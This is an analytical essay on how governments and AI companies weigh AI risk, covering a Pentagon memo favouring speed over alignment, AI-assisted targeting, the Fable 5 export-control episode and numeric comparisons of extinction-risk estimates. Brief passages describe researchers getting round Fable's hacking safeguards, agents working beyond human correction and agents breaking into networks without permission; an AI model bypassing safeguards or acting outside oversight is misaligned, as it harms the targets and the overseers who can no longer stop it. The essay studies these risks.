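Hegseth made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying AI models. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing and hiring, but also testing and certification. Staff must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use" of the model, whatever limits the supplier normally sets.

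The memo launched seven showcase projects. In one, AI agents help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Hegseth ordered measures of how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but no separate measure of how often it fails.

The United States was not in a major war that January, and Hegseth wrote that its military led its adversaries in adopting AI. Staff who think as if they are at war value holding back less, which raises their critical risk, just as fear of a severe defeat does. Hegseth's instruction can change only what his officials assume when they decide, not how much a delay would actually harm the country.

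Part of the memo is an ordinary complaint about slow procurement. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy but agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). Hegseth explained the strategy in more warlike terms, saying in a speech that month that the department was done running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race" (quoted in Lokmat Times, *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit*, 2026).

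The department also follows the companies' pace. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its research, promised in the same week to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". The 30 days begin when a company releases a model, so they never began for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September. Depending on commercial models therefore partly protects the military when its suppliers are cautious, but also partly exposes it to the risks they take when they rush.

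In July the Navy adopted its own strategy, which DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to ‘out-learn and out-fight’* (2026) describes as a seven-page document titled "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the strategy repeats Hegseth's trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment. The Navy wants language models and AI agents aboard its ships that keep working when an enemy jams communications. That makes military sense, but during jamming nobody ashore could correct or stop a malfunctioning agent, and the crew would have to notice the problem themselves.

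By July, American ships had shot down hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies. The Navy still made the same trade-off Hegseth had announced in January, before that war. Staff had been working on the strategy for more than a year, so the fighting may have come too late to influence it.

### What "imperfect alignment" covers

Hegseth did not define alignment or estimate the probability of catastrophe in his memo. He may have meant ordinary unreliability, as when a model misreads an image, invents a fact or refuses a legitimate request. Or he may have meant misalignment as researchers use the term, which could end in people losing control of AI.

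The context favours the modest meaning. The sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, and the rest of the memo doesn't mention loss of control. Hegseth's stated worries about models are that "ideological" training makes them less truthful and that suppliers restrict what the military may do with them. Other officials also use "alignment" loosely. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure a model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

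The two meanings imply very different appetites for risk. Suppose success is worth 100 and falling behind an enemy is worth −400. If the worst result of imperfect alignment is a botched operation worth −100, even failure is better than falling behind, so an official should go ahead whatever the odds. If the worst result is a catastrophe worth −900, the official should go ahead only if its probability is below 50%, and must estimate that probability first. Hegseth gave no estimate, which suggests that he had recoverable failures in mind or had not considered catastrophic ones.

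His staff must apply the sentence to everything from a chatbot that drafts paperwork to agents that help run a battle, but they cannot tell from it where the comparison stops being safe.

The White House used more precise language in a presidential memorandum on AI and national security signed on 5 June, which called for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to ensure this and directed no money to it, but repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month.

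They also doubt that speed and testing are opposed, because soldiers who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it. On HalluLens, a 2025 trivia test, frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The range shows how much reliability can vary between models, though a trivia test from that year is weak evidence of how newer models perform in an operations room. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its showcase projects and has not explained why. If hurried testing is one of the reasons, some of the risk the Pentagon took did not speed up the projects.

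### Targets in Iran and Gaza

The war against Iran in early 2026 was the first in which the American military is known to have relied heavily on a frontier model. Central Command used Claude, through the targeting platform Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The system's capacity later reached 5,000 targets a day, according to a book on Project Maven.

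Suppose 20 analysts are on duty at all times to check the targets the system proposes. They have about 29 minutes for each target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than six at 5,000. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, the number of errors they must find rises from 20 a day to 100. The staffing and the 2% are invented, and Central Command has published no error rate. People also tend to defer to output that looks certain, and Kane and Chaudhry think that precise coordinates and tidy rankings make this worse.

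In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, told him that the army approved Lavender for wide use after a manual check of several hundred cases found it was wrong about 10% of the time. They also said that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike. If the 10% held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

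If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew about the 10% error rate and went ahead, which is risk acceptance in the strict sense. But the danger fell almost entirely on Palestinians, so the case resembles the hazard externality at least as much as fear of defeat. Israel had just suffered the deadliest attack in its history, and its commanders may have been frightened. They may also have given little weight to the people they would kill by mistake, and the error rate is consistent with either explanation. An army's acceptance of a 10% error rate in strikes on other people also doesn't suggest that it would accept a 10% chance of a disaster that included its own country.

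### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was losing its government business while its model, Claude, was helping to choose targets in Iran. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using Claude in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic challenged the label in court.

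A government that thought a model would endanger its forces would be unlikely to use it to plan air strikes, so the label looks more like a penalty in a contract dispute than a judgment about safety.

OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It cited similar limits, according to The Decoder, but relied on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them. By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one. Competition therefore weakened the company that had refused, much as AI executives say it would weaken any of them that stopped alone.

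The government had a respectable argument that elected officials, unlike a private company, answer for how the country fights. A defence secretary could reject every limit in a supplier's contract and still impose stricter ones of his own, so the dispute is mainly evidence about who sets the limits. An announcement in November further weakens it as evidence that the government is willing to take large risks. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, which is fairly close to the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had asked for.

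### The government stops Fable 5

In June 2026 the same administration forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but Fable had safeguards that blocked help with hacking. Within days Amazon's researchers found a way around some of those safeguards.

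Accounts of what followed partly conflict. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had demanded the model's removal within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

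On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that placed both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models in the United States or elsewhere. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By the company's account, the trick was to ask Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

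On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic had added safeguards that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The company also promised to let federal agencies test its future frontier models before release. OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them in July.

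This is one of very few cases in which a company and a government judged the same danger at the same time. The government wanted to stop and the company wanted to continue. If military fear always made states bolder, one would expect the opposite. The government acted only three days after the release, against a leading American developer, during a race with China.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic stood to lose revenue and the government did not. The two sides also disagreed about how large the danger was, so the government may have been more alarmed without being less tolerant of risk. Some observers suspected that the order was further punishment of Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was legal warfare against the company or extreme hawkishness on national security.

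The order's terms show that the government feared enemy hackers. A ban on foreigners would have left every American free to use Fable, which makes no sense if the danger is a model that escapes human control. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. The same military motive therefore led Hegseth to hurry AI into service and Lutnick to hold it back. A government that thinks about threats seems willing to take risks with AI it can use as a weapon but cautious about AI that others could use against it, and misalignment fits neither category.

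The administration has avoided permanent powers of this kind. Its June executive order makes testing of advanced models voluntary and rules out licensing. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI), which covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the accord relies on the companies to police themselves. Neither the order nor the accord restrains the armed forces.

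### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also called for care, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His reasons are partly military and partly commercial. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", which is a winner-take-all expectation. He also told a reporter that he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", a commercial objection that a chief executive could also make.

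Bessent combined the two motives when he told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay at the frontier. On this view, a company that slows down weakens the country, so the government has a reason to discourage the restraint that Amodei and Altman were asking for.

Chinese commentators also rejected a slowdown. Analysts in Global Times said American leaders wanted to turn a brief advantage into a lasting one. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips, and on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on what China may buy or rent. A country in that position has good reason to fear that a pause would keep it behind, while the leader fears that a pause would let its rival catch up. Either fear can lead a country to refuse a pause, even though both can't be right about the same one.

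Chinese leaders have warned about the danger too. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapons of the AI age". The Chinese military is still seeking AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets, according to Georgetown University research on thousands of its procurement requests, reported by The Decoder. No published Chinese order resembles Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment, but China publishes far less about its military planning than the United States does, so its generals may well have given similar instructions in private.

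In late September the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each used its own vocabulary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The July attack on Hugging Face makes it easy to imagine American AI agents breaking into a Chinese network without anyone's permission. China would then have to guess whether Washington had ordered the break-in. A quick message through the channel could stop the accident from becoming a conflict, though the channel would not make such accidents less likely.

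The November agreement on human involvement is less substantial. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the summit, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from Bessent's television interview. He said it covers "major" military actions, without defining the term, and insisted that it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. About seven weeks before the summit, Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The two leaders gave up little, because neither is likely to want a machine to start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

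### What a real war might change

None of these governments has yet had to choose between losing a war and deploying an AI system that it believed might cause a catastrophe. Iran could hurt American forces but not conquer the United States. Ukraine does face conquest and uses AI to guide drones, but a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres cannot escape human control for long. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have not fought each other since the Korean War in the 1950s.

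A simple calculation suggests which decisions a serious war would change first. Suppose a month of testing would cut a new system's chance of failing from 5% to 1%, and losing the war counts as a loss of 400.

| Loss if the system fails | Value of a month of testing | Added chance of defeat that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a failure the country can recover from) | 4 | 1 percentage point |
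| 900 (a catastrophe) | 36 | 9 percentage points |

In a hard war, a month's delay could easily raise the chance of defeat by one percentage point, so commanders would soon stop testing ordinary tools, and they might be right to. A government would expect a nine-point rise in a month only if it were close to collapse or convinced that the new system would decide the war. If it expected defeat to be as bad as the catastrophe, as Japan's leaders roughly did in 1941, a four-point rise would be enough reason to skip testing.

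This assumes that officials know the 5% figure. War would make the risk harder to estimate, because they would be cutting tests, and a desperate government would be inclined to believe the lowest estimate it hears. War could also reveal some failures sooner. Troops quickly discover which equipment doesn't work, and a system that killed its own side would lose support much faster in battle than during procurement. But this helps only when a failure leaves someone able to withdraw the system.

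The Navy's strategy calls for an "AI War Council" by the end of 2026, which will approve changes to the rules on deploying AI before any war begins. Officers who decide in peacetime can read the test results and argue about them, but they will have to guess what AI models will be able to do in a future war. Once they have approved the changes, nobody has to weigh the risk again when a war starts.

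## Putting the figures on one scale

Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at one in three or higher, and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. These similar figures are hard to compare because Kennedy's covered about two weeks, Amodei gave no time period, and they had different disasters in mind.

| Who and when | Figure | Event | Period | Who would be harmed | Could they stop the risk? | Where the figure comes from |
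|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1962 | 33–50% | The Soviet Union goes to war | About two weeks | Both countries and many others | Mostly, by giving way | A remark after the crisis |
| Bundy, 1962 | Up to 1% | Nuclear war | About two weeks | Both countries and many others | No, he advised | A judgment published in 1988 |
| Compton, 1942 | 3 in a million | The bomb destroys the Earth | One explosion | Everyone | Yes, by his account | A 1959 interview |
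| FAA, 2018 | About 1% | Another 737 MAX crash | Six months | Passengers and crew | Yes, by grounding the aircraft | A calculation after the first crash |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Possibly everyone | Only his company's part | An answer at a conference |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Everyone | No | A personal judgment |

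Compton's figure is the highest risk he would accept, while the others are estimates of a risk. Bundy and Hubinger could not stop the danger themselves, so their estimates are not of risks they chose to accept.

### Converting the event

One way to compare the estimates is by the chance that an average person anywhere in the world would die. Converting Kennedy's odds requires guessing that a war between the superpowers had an even chance of turning nuclear and that a nuclear war would have killed one person in five. His lower odds then imply a 3.3% chance of death for each person. Bundy's estimate already refers to nuclear war, so it requires only the second guess and comes to at most 0.2%.

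Converting Amodei's 25% into a chance of death also requires a guess about how many people would die in the bad outcomes. If he meant only extinction, each person's chance of death is 25%. If everyone dies in a fifth of the bad outcomes and nobody dies in the rest, it is 5%. If war was certain to turn nuclear, the upper end of Kennedy's odds gives 10%. Which man's figure is higher therefore depends on guesses that neither of them made.

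### Converting the period

If a total risk P is spread evenly over n years, the risk in each year is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Spread over ten years, Amodei's 25% comes to about 2.8% a year. Over twenty years it is 1.4% a year, and over fifty, 0.6%. The twenty-year rate equals about one chance in 1,800 every two weeks, and Kennedy's one in three is about 600 times as high.

A long period can also make a small risk look large. In 1980 advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limiting each reactor's chance of a large-scale fuel melt to one in 10,000 a year, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A hundred reactors that just met this limit would have a 33% chance of at least one melt in forty years. That matches Kennedy's lower odds, although most people would find the reactors far less frightening.

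It is doubtful that AI risk is spread evenly over the years. If the danger comes mainly from the first systems that people can't control, one or two years may account for nearly all of the 25%.

A yearly rate also measures how dangerous a year is, not how much risk a leader accepts in a decision. Kennedy faced all of his risk in one crisis, but the head of an AI company can reconsider every year. Deciding to continue in 2026 therefore means accepting that year's risk, plus any later risk that the year's work makes unavoidable, which may be less than the full 25%. For example, a company that speeds up its rivals, or trains a model that is later stolen, has accepted some later risk even if it stops the following year.

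The conversion is more useful for comparing AI with nuclear weapons in general. The absence of nuclear war since 1962 does not rule out an annual risk of 1%, which would compound to about 18% over twenty years, not far below Amodei's figure. If the risk was that high, successive presidents accepted it by each keeping the arsenal, rather than in a single decision.

### What safety regulators allow

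In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs and later on civilian nuclear power, tried to find out how much technological risk people accept. He argued that society had found acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. That process worked for cars and power stations because people survived the errors, but it can't set a limit for extinction risk because no one would be left to make the correction.

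Starr also thought people demand stricter standards for risks that others impose on them than for those they choose. For example, people may accept a danger from skiing that they would not tolerate from a nearby factory. According to the summary *Facts and Fears* (2009), later research by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein raised doubts about this view. If Starr was right, a founder's willingness to risk his own life does little to justify imposing that risk on eight billion other people. The same applies to a president who puts the citizens of neutral countries at risk.

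Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, about the level of the everyday risks people normally accept. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

The regulator took longer to settle on numbers. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a typical American reactor, so officials licensed reactors on the judgment that they posed no "undue risk". In 1976 the NRC's advisers suggested limiting the chance of an accident about as harmful as a mid-sized airliner crash to one in a million per reactor per year. The NRC later set the objective that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the matching figure for cancer deaths, 0.1% of the risk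 from other causes. The NRC treats these percentages as goals rather than limits, so a reactor that misses one does not automatically have to close.

The next table gives some of these figures as one person's chance of dying in a year. It assumes that other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, and that the AI risks are entirely risks of extinction and are spread evenly.

| Limit or estimate | Yearly chance of death |
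|---|---|
| NRC objective for sudden deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Starr's upper limit for nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 |
| One percentage point of AI risk over twenty years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hubinger's 10% over ten years | 1 in 95 |
| Amodei's 25% over twenty years | 1 in 70 |

Hubinger named both an event and a period, so his is the only AI figure here whose meaning we don't have to guess. It is about a hundred times Starr's upper limit. The single percentage point is one company's attributable risk when four others are also building, and it is still five times the limit.

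Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI arms race has loosened the standards inherited from the Cold War. American engineers worked out strict limits for nuclear technology while their country was competing with the Soviet Union, but AI companies and some AI safety organizations now cite competition with China as a reason to relax safety requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who is deciding how much risk to accept. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society should choose how much to accept.

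Their argument fits military AI well. The armed forces already have a safety standard that defines acceptable risk, and a year after the paper Hegseth created a board that could waive rules on testing and certification. But the history is less reassuring than they suggest. Governments set strict limits on the risk of reactor and nuclear weapons accidents, but no such limit on the risk of nuclear war. If that risk was 1% a year, and a war would have killed one person in five, the arsenals exposed people to twenty times Starr's upper limit. AI may therefore be moving from the strict limits governments set for accidents to the much higher risk they accepted from war.

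Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reject the AI rows in the table because they regard existential risk from AI as speculative, but their complaint about relaxed testing doesn't depend on that risk being real.

### How much extinction risk could be worth running

The NRC compares the danger of a reactor with that of other ways to generate electricity. AI would have no such substitute if it could do what its developers hope, so a limit has to take account of what people would lose by going without it. The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate one in a paper that a journal published in 2024. In the working version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. A planner who counts everyone's welfare should use it if that chance is below

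1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

This is the critical risk, with extinction valued at zero.

The answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

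| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds so little at γ = 2 because an average American in the model already has six-sevenths of the most well-being that money can buy. Gaining the remaining seventh would justify a risk of about 14%, but ordinary growth would eventually supply much of the same gain, which lowers the cut-off to 7.1%.

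The value of longer life has no such ceiling. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extinction takes away those same years of life. At γ = 2, Amodei's 25% is therefore about five times the highest acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but just within the limit if AI also halves the death rate. Amodei expects AI to cure diseases, so under Jones's model he could accept 25% without being reckless.

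Jones notes that the calculation doesn't let the planner wait for safety research to reduce the risk. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. On a smaller scale, the NRC's advisers proposed giving extra weight to reactor accidents that kill many people at once, with a coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is used as an exponent, one accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 separate deaths.

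In the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, one commenter made a similar objection, saying that the model "massively overvalues" options that risk extinction. Another compared the cut-off to the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for much the same quantity.

The model also implies that the rich should accept less risk than the poor, because extra consumption is worth less to them. A billionaire founder of an AI company therefore can't justify a high risk by what he would gain in consumption, unless he is unusually willing to gamble. He would have to point to longer lives or benefits to others.

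### Whether to wait, and for whom

Once AI can save lives, each year of delay has a cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have made. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as

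(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

An average of this kind doesn't show who gains. Bostrom notes that the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die. An operation that killed 96 out of 100 people and let the other four live for 1,400 years would pass the test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. His later models reduce this problem by valuing each additional year of life less, and he discusses how people's interests differ with age, health and wealth.

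When he also lets the planner wait, the results look much less extreme. With an initial risk of 20% that safety work cuts by 10% a year, people now alive do best to wait about eight months. An annual discount rate of 3% lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If the initial risk is 50%, they should wait 9.4 years even without discounting.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asks the same question about humanity's survival. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the chance that something else wipes out humanity that year. Binder was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. The table applies both approaches to Amodei's 25%, again assuming that safety work cuts the risk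 by 10% a year. It also assumes a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from causes other than AI.

| What the planner wants to preserve | Annual cost of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% of them die | 2.8 years | 19% |
| Humanity | 0.1% chance of extinction | 31 years | 0.9% |

The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people now alive, which makes the acceptable risk at launch about twenty times as high. In the comments on the forum version, one critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Living people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to survive them. Another commenter replied that this concern seems weak in practice, since birth rates are falling and most political debate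 is about people already alive.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the view is correct as it stands, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

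Counting future people does not always lower the acceptable risk. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double everyone's lifespan. A planner who counted all future generations equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, because those generations would live longer too. But future generations would lose almost nothing if AI arrived thirty years later and was much safer. Counting them therefore supports delaying AI much more strongly than giving it up.

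Even Bostrom's approach offers limited support for rushing. Anthropic's six-week delay is far shorter than Bostrom's 2.8 years, but the two are not directly comparable, because he assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch, while Anthropic was only postponing the training of its next model. Bostrom favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing to test it. But if safety work reduced a 25% risk by only 1% a year, people now alive would do best to launch at once.

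### Which comparisons survive

Kennedy's one in three and Amodei's 25% are no longer similar after conversion. Kennedy's figure can fall to a few percent or less when restated as an average person's chance of dying, and Amodei's can fall to 1.4% when restated as an annual rate. Kennedy also had more control over the danger, because he could end most of it by giving way, whereas Amodei's competitors would continue without him.

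Comparisons with reactor limits are much more reliable, because the gap is so large. If everyone died in 1% of Amodei's bad outcomes, the extinction risk over twenty years would still exceed Starr's upper limit. Such estimates may be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had far better data than anyone predicting the effects of AI. But a decision that relied on an estimate is no more cautious if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

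States also exceed the reactor limit by a wide margin. If a nuclear war killed one person in five, Bundy's 1% chance of war, the low estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, would have given each person as much risk in two weeks as Starr's upper limit allows in twenty years. Presidents and AI executives therefore both accept far more risk than ordinary safety regulation allows, but comparing them with the reactor limits does not show which of the two accepts more.
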